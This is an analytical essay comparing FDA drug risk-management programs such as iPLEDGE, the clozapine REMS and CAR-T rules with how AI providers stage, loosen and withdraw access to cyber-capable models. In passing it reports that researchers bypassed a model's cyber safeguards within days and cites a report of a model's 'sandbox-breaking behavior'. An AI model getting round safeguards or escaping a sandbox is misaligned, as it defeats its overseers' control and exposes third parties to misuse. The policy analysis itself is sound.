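- Patients can get the drug only in certain settings, such as hospitals.
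- Patients need evidence that they can use it safely, such as a laboratory result.
- Patients undergo monitoring while they take it.
- Patients enroll in a registry.

Each element must address a specific serious risk named on the drug's label without unduly burdening patients, especially those who are seriously ill or have trouble reaching health care. A manufacturer that violates its REMS can face penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, and up to $10 million if the violations continue. Manufacturers of brand-name drugs usually have to submit assessments of the program by 18 months, three years and seven years after approval. For the riskiest drugs, the FDA often wants assessments every six months or every year.

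### One isotretinoin prescription

Isotretinoin, first sold as Accutane, can clear severe acne when other treatments have failed. It can also cause miscarriage and serious birth defects. Since 2006, American patients have been able to get it only through a program called iPLEDGE.

Suppose a 22-year-old woman asked her dermatologist for isotretinoin in 2019. The dermatologist, who had already registered with iPLEDGE, gave her a pregnancy test, explained the risks and enrolled her. The patient signed consent forms and chose two methods of contraception. She then had to wait at least 30 days and take a second test at a certified laboratory.

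When the patient's pregnancy test came back negative, her dermatologist entered the result and her two methods of contraception into the iPLEDGE system. The patient logged in separately, entered the same two methods and answered questions about the risks. Her pharmacy, which also had to be registered, got authorization from the system before giving her up to 30 days' supply of isotretinoin, which she had to collect within seven days of the test. She repeated the test, the questions and the trip to the pharmacy every month until her treatment ended, and took a final test a month after that.

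The pharmacy's check is the strongest part of this design, because a missing test or an unanswered question stops the prescription without anyone having to notice a problem. But the system can confirm only that the patient took a test and named two contraceptives, not that she uses them.

The process could also delay treatment for reasons unrelated to safety. A patient who missed the seven-day window for her first prescription, perhaps because her insurer was slow to approve it, had to wait 19 days before trying again. In late 2023 the FDA told manufacturers to end that wait, drop the requirement for a certified laboratory and let prescribers allow home pregnancy tests during treatment.

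### Whether the programs prevented harm

Women continued to become pregnant while taking isotretinoin. Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011) studied 9,912 women who could become pregnant and received the drug through Kaiser Permanente in Southern California over four years spanning the start of iPLEDGE. They found 29 pregnancies exposed to the drug. The rate was about 3.1 per 1,000 courses of treatment before iPLEDGE and 2.7 afterward, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few cases, the study would probably not have detected even a halving of the rate.

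The study also compared iPLEDGE with an earlier, looser program, in which doctors put a yellow sticker on each prescription to show that the patient had met the conditions. The study therefore provides little evidence about what would happen with no restrictions.

Tkachenko and colleagues (2019) counted pregnancies reported to the FDA's database of side effects. Reports peaked at 768 in 2006, the year iPLEDGE started, and ranged from 218 to 310 a year between 2011 and 2017. The decline looks more encouraging, but the count also depends on how many people take isotretinoin and how many pregnancies they report. A new program that asks everyone to report pregnancies can raise the count in its first year even if fewer women become pregnant.

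The results for fast-acting fentanyl were worse. These lozenges, sprays and tablets, known as TIRF products, treat sudden bursts of cancer pain in people who already take opioids around the clock. The same dose can stop the breathing of someone whose body is not used to opioids. From 2012, outpatients could get the products only if they, their prescriber and their pharmacy had enrolled in a shared REMS.

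Rollman and colleagues (2019) obtained thousands of pages of FDA records about the program through a freedom of information request. In surveys, most prescribers knew that patients without opioid tolerance should not take the products. Yet insurance claims suggested that about 35% to 55% of the patients who received them lacked that tolerance. The true share may be lower, because claims data can miss opioids that a patient paid for in cash. Even so, prescribers learned the rule through certification but did not always follow it. In December 2020 the FDA tightened the program, requiring prescribers to document a patient's opioid tolerance with each outpatient prescription.

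The Inspector General found in a 2013 report that the FDA often could not tell whether a REMS worked. The agency approved 199 REMS between 2008 and 2011, and 99 were still required in 2012. The investigators examined manufacturers' assessments of 49 programs. Nearly half of the assessments lacked some of the information the FDA had requested, and ten missed their deadlines. The FDA concluded that seven of the 49 programs met all their goals.

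The other 42 programs may still have protected patients, since some assessments may have been too incomplete to judge. The FDA had no reliable methods for measuring effectiveness, and it could request particular data from manufacturers but not require them. It missed its own 60-day review target for all but one of the assessments, which left manufacturers less time to fix problems before the next assessment. The report is old, and the FDA agreed with six of its seven recommendations, so the system may have improved.

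### Clozapine: the same risk with fewer rules

The FDA formally ended the clozapine REMS on June 13, 2025, although the drug had not become any safer. The FDA (2025) states that the risk of severe neutropenia is greatest in the first months of treatment but never reaches zero, and that frequent blood tests are still necessary.

More prescribers understood the risk than in 1989, and medical training and guidelines covered it more thoroughly. The FDA based its decision on published research, reports of side effects, and studies with Brigham and Women's Hospital, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the FDA's own Sentinel monitoring system. Together, the studies covered 20 years of data and examined how often patients developed neutropenia and whether doctors ordered the tests.

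Throughout those years, US rules linked the supply of clozapine to blood tests, so records of how often doctors tested their patients may overstate how often they will test without the rules.

The program also caused harm. Prescribers, pharmacies and patients had to enroll, and before dispensing the drug, a pharmacy had to confirm that the patient's blood count had been reported. According to Psychiatric News (2025), prescribers and patient groups testified that this paperwork sometimes led to life-threatening interruptions in treatment. An FDA advisory committee voted 14–1 in November 2024 to eliminate key parts of the program.

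The FDA made the final decision and acted on it before the formalities were complete. *Information on Clozapine* (2025) announced on February 24 that the agency no longer expected anyone to participate in the central program that collected patients' blood counts. The label still carries the FDA's most prominent type of warning and a schedule for blood tests, and patients and doctors can still report side effects. But because nobody has to send in blood counts anymore, the FDA will have to use other records to find out if doctors gradually stop testing.

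### CAR-T: removing one condition at a time

In CAR-T therapy, doctors take a patient's immune cells, alter them to attack a blood cancer and return them to the body. The treatment can set off a dangerous immune reaction called cytokine release syndrome or damage the nervous system. The REMS therefore limited the treatment to specially certified hospitals and clinics. Before giving a patient the cells, they had to have at least two doses of tocilizumab, a drug that treats the immune reaction, available for that patient.

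The FDA relaxed the program in two steps. In June 2024, according to its *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS) for Autologous Chimeric Antigen Receptor (CAR)* (2024), the agency dropped the training materials and the duty to report certain side effects to the REMS, because manufacturers already had to report side effects under ordinary rules. It kept hospital certification and the tocilizumab requirement.

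A year later it dropped those too. FDA (2025) cited doctors' extensive experience with the therapies, established guidelines for treating the side effects, and stable rates of reported reactions. Stable rates are more convincing here than in many other settings because the reactions usually appear soon after treatment, while doctors are watching the patient closely.

Doctors had also pushed for the change, though the FDA made the final decision. In June 2023, the American Society for Transplantation and Cellular Therapy (ASTCT) convened more than 70 clinicians, regulators, accreditors and manufacturers to discuss whether existing safety systems were sufficient, according to its *FDA Eliminate REMS for BCMA- and CD19-Directed Autologous CAR T Cell Immunotherapies* (2025). The society's members know the risks well, but they also benefit when the therapy is easier to provide.

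Travel was often the largest burden for patients. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA eliminates REMS for approved CAR-T therapies*, reports that patients had to stay near a treatment center for four weeks. The new labels reduce this to two weeks, with daily monitoring for at least the first week. The shorter stay should help people in rural areas most. The CLL Society, in *FDA Drops REMS, a Plan to Reduce Risk for CAR-T in CLL* (2025), expected little immediate effect on access, because the therapy is still expensive and complicated and few places offer it.

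Manufacturers must still study patients for 15 years after treatment, partly to see whether the altered cells cause new cancers. The FDA thus ended restrictions aimed at early reactions, which it understood well, but kept collecting evidence about a less understood risk that takes longer to appear.

### Mifepristone: restrictions in dispute

Mifepristone, taken with a second drug called misoprostol, ends an early pregnancy. Its conditions have changed several times since the FDA approved it in 2000:

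| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Approved through seven weeks of pregnancy, with restrictions on distribution |
| 2011 | Restrictions approved as a REMS |
| 2016 | Use extended to ten weeks |
| July 2020 – January 2021 | A court barred the FDA from enforcing in-person dispensing |
| April 2021 | The FDA announced that it would not enforce the rule during the COVID-19 emergency |
| January 2023 | In-person dispensing rule removed; pharmacy certification added |

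Before 2023, patients had to receive mifepristone in a clinic, medical office or hospital, which could mean a long trip to collect a pill they could take elsewhere. The FDA agreed to fully review the restrictions as part of a lawsuit, according to the Justice Department's *Supplemental Excerpts of Record* (2023). In 2021 it examined published studies, reports of side effects and information from the manufacturers, advocacy groups and plaintiffs. It concluded that it could drop the in-person rule if it also certified the pharmacies that dispense the drug.

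The court order and the pandemic had given the FDA an unusual chance to see what happened when people used the drug without the restriction. During those periods, mail-order pharmacies shipped the pills to patients on behalf of certified prescribers.

Opponents of the change argue that the FDA had weakened its own evidence. In 2016 it stopped requiring prescribers to report serious nonfatal complications, so a low number of reports in 2021 might partly reflect less reporting. Manufacturers still had to report the complications they learned about, and the FDA also relied on published studies, which do not depend on those reports. But the objection is a good general warning that relaxing a reporting requirement can make further relaxation look safer than it is.

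The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Mifepristone for Medical Termination of Pregnancy* describes the conditions that remain. Prescribers must certify that they can date a pregnancy and detect one outside the womb, and that they can provide surgery if needed or have arranged for someone else to provide it. The patient and prescriber must sign an agreement form. Pharmacies must be certified and able to ship with tracking, and any pharmacy that meets the requirements can qualify. Manufacturers submit periodic assessments, and the FDA inspects sites.

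RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection* reports a randomized trial in which some patients answered questions about medication abortion after signing the mifepristone agreement form and others answered before seeing it. Both groups were equally knowledgeable. A signature might still have legal value, but the trial found no sign that the form teaches patients anything they have not already learned from their provider.

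Some plaintiffs have argued in court that the current rules are too loose, and others that they are too strict. Louisiana argues that mailing the pills undermines its abortion ban. A federal appeals court reinstated the in-person rule, but on May 14, 2026, the Supreme Court blocked that order while the case continues, according to KFF's *Supreme Court Leaves Mifepristone Access Unchanged* (2026). In September, a panel of the appeals court questioned whether Louisiana had the right to sue.

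In July, by contrast, a federal judge in Virginia found that the FDA had not justified the remaining restrictions. Talking Points Memo's *Federal Judge Rules That FDA’s Mifepristone Restrictions Are Excessive, Unscientific and Unlawful* reports that the judge cited an estimate of 0.65 deaths per 100,000 medication abortions, compared with 2 per 100,000 patients given penicillin, which has no REMS. He also noted that the FDA had approved higher doses of mifepristone for Cushing's syndrome, a hormone disorder, without a REMS. He sent the rules back to the FDA to reconsider.

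A third lawsuit, which seeks to overturn the drug's approval, is on hold until the FDA finishes a new safety review, according to Common Dreams' *Court Lets US Abortion Pill Access Continue* (2026). Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ordered that review after anti-abortion groups called for it. *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the FDA expects to complete its study by mid-December and a report by March 2027, and will then decide whether to change the rules. Meanwhile, certified prescribers can still prescribe mifepristone by telehealth, and patients can receive it by mail.

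### What AI providers can copy

Certifying pharmacies to dispense mifepristone resembles vetting AI customers, but the pharmacy rules are more open than those for the most restricted AI models. A pharmacist can read the requirements, meet them and expect approval. A security firm applying for OpenAI's Daybreak Red also has to persuade OpenAI that it would strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. AI providers could use published, checkable conditions for most customers and judge applications case by case only for their most dangerous configurations.

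Providers could also apply the legal test for each element of a REMS to each limit on a configuration, naming the specific risk it addresses and considering the burden on legitimate users. An identity check would pass easily, because it makes stolen and invented identities harder to use. Amazon's restriction of Mythos 5 to one service tier would be harder to justify, because Amazon has not explained which risk, if any, the restriction reduces.

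The isotretinoin pharmacy check also has a useful AI equivalent. Before a model attacks a server, the provider's software could require a current authorization from the server's owner, much as the pharmacy requires a recent negative pregnancy test. This check would be stronger than asking the customer once a year to promise good behavior. It would not work for a customer who only asks for exploit code, because that code can run against any server with the same flaw.

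A duty to report incidents also carries over to AI, provided that approved customers are not the only ones who can report. A patient's family can report a side effect to the FDA even if the doctor does not. AI providers could similarly take reports from hospitals, software makers and others who have no account but may be harmed by misuse.

Regular review is worth copying, but not on the FDA's standard schedule. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and a newer version by September, but an assessment of Mythos 5 after 18 months would not be due until December 2027. Reviews every few months, plus one for each new model, would suit AI better.

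An AI provider could remove conditions one at a time, as the FDA did with CAR-T therapies. It might first drop a duplicate form and keep the identity checks and monitoring. If misuse then increased, it would have fewer possible causes to investigate.

### Where the comparison fails

Limiting quantity works better for medicines than for AI models. An isotretinoin patient who deceives her doctor gets 30 days of pills, and taking them uses them up. But a customer who deceives an AI provider may need only one answer, such as a software exploit, which he can keep, copy and sell. Limiting the number of requests doesn't solve this, because even one exploit is unsafe.

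Medicines and AI models also differ in who bears the risk. A clozapine patient who develops a fever has a strong reason to see a doctor because she is the one in danger. The victims of an AI-assisted break-in never agreed to the risk, and the person who caused the harm wants to hide it. Most drug programs rely on informed consent, which doesn't protect these victims. Isotretinoin is a partial exception because it can harm a fetus, but the patient usually wants to avoid that harm too.

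The fentanyl program is probably the closest medical match for AI, because some people seek opioids to misuse or sell and some prescribers profit from ignoring the rules. Certification also appears to have changed behavior least in that program. This is weak evidence about AI, since many of the improper prescriptions may have come from careless doctors rather than dishonest ones. Still, the clozapine and CAR-T programs are little reassurance for AI providers, because almost everyone involved in them wanted to prevent the harm.

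Drugs also stay the same long enough for evidence to accumulate. Clozapine is the same molecule it was in 1989, so a study from 2005 was still relevant in 2025. A new AI model may be able to do things that its predecessor could not. Attackers can also learn to get around its safeguards, whereas the white blood cells that doctors count in clozapine patients do not adapt to being monitored.

Records that hospitals and insurers keep for their own purposes also helped the FDA, which can use them to look for harm after a REMS ends. Most evidence about how people use an AI model exists only in the provider's logs, if anyone keeps them. A provider that loosens a limit and stores less data at the same time may have no comparable way to discover a mistake.

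The most important institutional difference is that a drug company does not decide when its product's REMS ends. The clozapine manufacturers had to wait for the FDA, which heard objections in a public meeting and published its reasons. AI providers mostly decide for themselves when to lift restrictions on their products, and they earn money from wider access.

Manufacturers still run the programs, so an outside regulator does not remove every conflict of interest. Makers of generic drugs accused Celgene of using its safety program as an excuse not to sell them the samples they needed to develop cheaper copies of thalidomide. In 2019 Congress gave generic manufacturers a right to sue for samples. AI companies that vet their own competitors could face the same accusation, but a rejected competitor has no similar law to use against them.

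Regulators are also slow, and they can come under political pressure. Clozapine patients waited 35 years for the FDA to end its restrictions, far longer than any AI model has stayed in use. Mifepristone's rules now depend on three lawsuits and a review that one side expects to restrict the drug, so clinics can't be sure which rules will apply next year. The export order of June 2026 caused similar uncertainty for Anthropic and its customers.

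## How restrictions are relaxed, and sometimes reimposed

AI providers loosen their limits much faster than the FDA does. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to about 50 organizations it had chosen. By October, a freelance security researcher with an ordinary paid plan could apply for access. Some limits tightened during the same months, and others have no end date.

### Four ways to loosen a limit

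A provider can relax restrictions by admitting more customers, offering the configuration in more regions or products, permitting more tasks, or making its safeguards more precise so that they block fewer harmless requests.

Admitting more customers adds people who might misuse the configuration or lose their credentials, so the provider mainly needs to know how well its vetting works. Offering the configuration in another product may keep the same customers but bring weaker records or a slower way to shut off access. Permitting more tasks gives new capabilities to everyone who already has access, including anyone the vetting should have excluded. Making a safeguard more precise can be done without helping people who misuse the configuration, so it is the easiest change to defend.

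Outsiders can't easily tell when a safeguard has become more precise, because a more lenient one also stops fewer harmless requests. Suppose 10,000 requests include 100 harmful ones, and a provider replaces its classifier:

| Classifier | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 95 | 5 |
| More precise | 100 | 95 | 5 |
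| More lenient | 100 | 80 | 20 |

Honest customers would notice no difference between the two replacements, but the lenient one lets through four times as many harmful requests. A provider that announces that it is blocking fewer requests should therefore also publish the share of attacks its safeguards still stop.

### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has used all four methods since April:

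| Date in 2026 | Change | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview goes to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organizations | Starting point |
| June 2 | Anthropic announces about 150 more organizations | More customers |
| June 9 | Fable 5 opens to everyone, and Glasswing partners can move to Mythos 5 | General release with new safeguards |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends both models after a government order | Access withdrawn |
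| June 26 – July 1 | Mythos 5 returns for selected US organizations, then Fable 5 for everyone | Access partly restored, with a stricter cyber classifier on Fable |
| August 7 | Fable 5 answers more biology questions | More precise safeguards |
| August 21 | Mythos 5 starts running inside Claude Security | More products |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 can look for software flaws; Mythos 5.1 goes only to US organizations | More tasks, more precise safeguards |
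| October 6 | Security professionals can apply for Mythos 5.1 | More customers |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launch | Fewer blocked requests |

*Project Glasswing* (2026) states that Anthropic initially had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. The company hoped to release other models of the same class once it had better safeguards, which it intended to try first on a less risky Opus model. Testing on a weaker model exposes the safeguards to real traffic and limits the harm from mistakes. But attackers have less reason to try hard to bypass a weaker model's safeguards, so a good record there is limited evidence that the same safeguards will protect a stronger model.

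The organizations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic wrote on June 2 that a general release would need highly robust safeguards it had not yet developed. One week later it released Fable 5 and described the safeguards as robust enough.

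Anthropic did not explain in the launch announcement what changed that week. It may have been waiting for final test results, or it may have written the June 2 passage earlier. It did publish some of its evidence, in which an outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of the tester's harmful single-message cyber requests, even when the tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. That was a good result against known techniques, but Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards within days.

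#### Tighter in July, looser by September

Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique but interrupted ordinary debugging more often. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that US government researchers described the new safeguards as "extraordinarily strong." According to Anthropic, the researchers had tested both the old and new versions and applied this praise to both, so it does not show how much the new classifier added.

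Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards in August. At launch, they had blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, created new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research requests. It later reported that the new safeguards fired 85% less often on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine.

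Fable now usually answers patients' questions about blood tests, but Anthropic continued to send questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so virologists may have noticed little change.

Fable 5.1 brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards, partly because the model was now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic compared the new safeguards with Fable 5's previous ones, presumably the stricter July version. If so, part of the reduction reversed the increase in interventions from July.

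Anthropic still did not allow Fable 5.1 to develop exploits, do penetration testing or scan compiled programs for flaws, and sent these requests to its Opus models. This restriction is sensible if writing an exploit is much harder than finding the flaw. It protects less against an attacker who can take Fable's findings and write the exploit with another model.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, although they are the same model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to remaining cyber safeguards that intervened in tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

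#### More people, with different permissions

Until October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic then divided it into three tiers, all of which include Mythos:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, validating flaws | Individuals and organizations | No default limit | Two days |
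| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic could admit many more people because it no longer had to give everyone the same permissions. An independent researcher can use Mythos to analyze malware but not to develop an exploit. The Glasswing partners moved to Specialized Access.

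Red Team Access requires fairly specific evidence. A small testing firm without industry accreditation can instead show that it registered at least a year ago, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval, but a firm can see what it lacks. If rejected, it can reapply after seven days and use Defense Access in the meantime if it already qualifies.

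Mythos 5.2 became available through this program and its life-sciences counterpart, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. This November figure can't be combined with September's 60% to calculate a total reduction, because the September figure counts interventions in Claude Code sessions, while the November one counts requests in early tests.

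### OpenAI's older and newer models

OpenAI's Daybreak program shows a different pattern, in which customers generally need a higher tier for newer models. OpenAI currently applies these settings:

| Models | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
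| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals for existing users only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

A model's age does not fully explain how strictly it is restricted. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra more strictly than GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which belong to the same generation. OpenAI does not say why, but it is probably because Astra is more capable.

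The settings also don't show whether any model has moved from Red to Blue, because they cover only the present. If OpenAI does move models down as newer ones arrive, Blue customers will get each model some months after Red customers do. During that time, OpenAI can learn how Red customers use the model, and defenders can patch the flaws the model finds.

An old model adds less to what attackers can already do as their other tools improve, though it remains just as good at writing exploits. If those tools are still less capable than the model, six months of waiting is a poor reason to loosen its safeguards.

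### Azure's remaining approval

Microsoft once required customers to register before they could use OpenAI's models on Azure. It now lets all Azure customers use the models it sells without registering, except for models it designates as limited access. Customers still need Microsoft's approval for weaker filters and modified abuse monitoring.

Microsoft has relaxed restrictions on the standard versions much more than on the less-moderated ones. It makes sense to relax the general registration requirement first, because it burdens every customer, including those who are content with the filters. The end of general registration doesn't mean that Microsoft will soon stop requiring approval for weaker filters.

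### What triggers a relaxation

Anthropic most often cites better safeguards as its reason for relaxing restrictions. In April it promised that progress on safeguards would come before a general release, and in June it announced that it had made enough progress. Anthropic considered test results in making the decision, and it judged for itself which results were good enough. The public condition did not specify what share of attacks the safeguards had to stop, so outsiders could not check whether Anthropic had met it.

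Anthropic also presented Fable 5.1 partly as a response to customer complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Customers are a good source of information about false positives because they know which work the safeguards interrupt. But people harmed by misuse often aren't customers, so a provider that relies on customer feedback will hear much more about excessive safeguards than about weak ones.

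Anthropic has sometimes needed government consent to relax restrictions on Mythos. After the June order, it could restore Mythos 5 only to organizations the government had approved. It released Mythos 5.1 only to US organizations while it discussed foreign partners with officials. It still reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

The published explanations rely less on observed use. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. This is good evidence that access helped defenders, but the announcement includes no comparable figure for attempted misuse.

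The evidence that competitors influence these decisions is mostly indirect. Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. It used this forecast to argue that defenders needed access quickly. Competition may also have affected the timing of Fable 5, but the forecast doesn't establish that. The case for relaxing a limit is stronger once people can download an open model that is equally good at the restricted task. A general-purpose open model that is good at coding but poor at writing exploits would not strengthen the case for relaxing a limit on writing exploits.

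OpenAI's published review factors cover who can get Red access, but not what would lead the company to make GPT-6.2 Sol less restrictive for Blue customers.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, leaves similar gaps. It lists staged access as an example of a safety measure for the most capable models. A developer might limit its API to vetted users at first and expand access gradually, based on monitoring after release. Under the code, developers should also decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. But it sets no number of users, waiting period or misuse rate for each stage, so two developers could both follow it and expand at very different speeds.

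### A break-even test

A simple calculation shows what a provider needs to estimate before it admits more people. Let v be the value that a new user gains, p the probability that the user attempts misuse, s the share of attempts that safeguards stop, and H the harm from each attempt that succeeds. On average, the benefit exceeds the harm if:

v > p(1 − s)H

The two are equal when:

H = v / [p(1 − s)]

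Suppose each user gains $2,000, 1 in 1,000 users attempts misuse, and safeguards stop 80% of attempts. The break-even harm per successful attempt is $2,000 / (0.001 × 0.2), or $10 million. Among 5,000 such users, five would attempt misuse and one would succeed, while the group would gain $10 million in total.

If a successful case typically causes $50,000 of harm, as might be true of some frauds, wider access easily passes this test. If it shuts down several hospitals, it probably fails. The result also depends heavily on the other estimates:

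| Change to the example | Break-even harm per successful case |
|---|---|
| None | $10 million |
| Safeguards stop 90% of attempts | $20 million |
| Half of the successful misusers could have done the same harm with another tool | $20 million |
| A new user gains only $200 | $1 million |
| The misuse probability is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 | About $2 million |

Providers often admit the people with the greatest need first, so later users may gain less from access. Later users may also be more likely to misuse the model if vetting becomes looser. Expanding access further can therefore be a bad idea even if earlier expansions were justified.

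The final row shows why uncertainty matters. The average of a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100 probability of misuse is about 1 in 200, because the high estimate is so much larger, although 1 in 1,000 may seem like a fair compromise. If the provider assumes 1 in 1,000, it loses far more if the true probability is ten times higher than it gains if the true probability is ten times lower.

The test also treats a dollar of benefit to a customer as equal to a dollar of harm to a stranger. Someone whose medical records were stolen might reasonably object that other people's productivity gains do not compensate them. A provider could account for this objection by requiring the benefits to be several times the expected harm.

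### Smaller steps and the cost of delay

Smaller steps help when a provider can learn something before most of the harm could occur. Suppose 10,000 people are waiting for access, each successful case of misuse costs $5 million, and the probability of misuse is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The other numbers stay the same.

If the probability is low, each user adds $1,900 of value after subtracting the expected harm, but if it is high, each user causes a net loss of $8,000. Admitting all 10,000 at once would lose an average of $30.5 million, so on those numbers the provider should refuse.

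But the provider could admit 500 people first and continue only if it sees no attempted misuse. If the probability is high, at least one of the 500 will almost certainly attempt misuse, and the provider will stop. If it is low, there is a 95% chance that nobody will, and the provider can admit the other 9,500. The provider would gain an average of about $6.8 million with this plan.

The provider admits people in stages because harm is hard to reverse. If the high probability is correct, a release to all 10,000 people would lead to about 20 successful cases, or $100 million of harm, while a release to the first 500 would lead to about one case. If turning the model off could undo the harm, the provider could admit everyone and correct its mistake later.

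This example overstates the value of small steps because it assumes that the provider notices every attempt and that the first 500 people resemble the rest. If the provider admits its 500 most trusted customers first, a lack of attempts among them will reveal little about the others.

Each step also delays legitimate use. If the $2,000 is a year's worth of value, every month of waiting costs the other 9,500 people about $1.6 million in total. In cybersecurity, delay can hurt people who never applied, because a flaw that a defender would have found stays open to attackers. A month-long stage is justified only if it has a realistic chance of changing the provider's decision.

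Releasing subjects separately can spare some users a delay. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, so programmers and accountants got it weeks or months earlier, by its estimate, than if it had waited for a more precise biology classifier. Biologists still had to wait, and although Anthropic wrote in June that some researchers would get access in the coming weeks, by September it had enrolled only its first participants and still described wider enrollment as coming soon.

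### Taking access back

A provider can withdraw access from one customer without changing the program for anyone else. Anthropic may narrow or end a customer's access to its cyber program if it sees activity that violates its policies. An earlier version of the rules, also from October, gave Anthropic this power without mentioning violations. Anthropic can also remove customers who use the program to serve their own clients without separate approval.

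Some withdrawals are automatic. If an organization using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose the restricted access until it is back within the limit. Administrators count as users, so promoting one more person to administrator could interrupt a whole team's work during an attack. This rule stops organizations from gradually adding people, but blocking only the additional user would achieve that with much less disruption.

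A provider might also narrow an organization's access when no one has misused it. When Anthropic reviews applications, it considers whether a government could compel the organization to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A security firm could raise either concern a year after approval by moving abroad or winning a large military contract.

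Conditions can tighten for everyone at once. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will require customers with Defense Access, the tier it opened most widely, to use a phishing-resistant login method instead of API keys. It gave customers about two months to prepare, and until the deadline they can use keys that expire within seven days.

OpenAI has also announced that it will retire GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027. Customers need another approval to move to GPT-6 Cyber, so even with this notice, a customer can be left without the replacement it prefers.

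Emergencies leave less time, as the June order showed. To make responses more predictable, Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared way to rate the severity of jailbreaks and decide how developers should respond. A minor bypass might lead to a classifier update, while one that unlocks most forbidden tasks could justify suspending the model. An agreed scale could have given Anthropic and the government the same questions to answer in their dispute over Amazon's findings, though it would not have settled the dispute.

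### Limits without an end date

Providers often describe a limit as temporary without committing to an end date. Anthropic blocked most biology questions "for the time being," and Microsoft offers modified filters only to certain customers "at this time." In Anthropic's cyber program, security products that let customers prompt the model directly are "not yet available."

The wording "not yet" is sometimes accurate. In early October, Anthropic was not accepting applications for more limited products, in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It has since opened applications for defensive products of this kind, provided that data retention is on. But customers can't tell from "not yet" how long a restriction will last.

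A provider has good reason not to promise a release date, because it may not know when its safeguards will be ready, and a public deadline could pressure it to release the configuration before they are. It can still promise a date for reviewing the limit. For example, it could publish a review every three months that states the risk the limit addresses, the evidence that would justify relaxing it, and what the provider has learned since the last review.

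Without a set review date, the provider may never check whether the limit is still useful. The customers it excludes may have moved to another provider and stopped complaining. After a review, the provider might also decide to keep the limit indefinitely, which may be right for a model that can attack power grids. It should then stop calling the limit temporary so that customers can make other plans.
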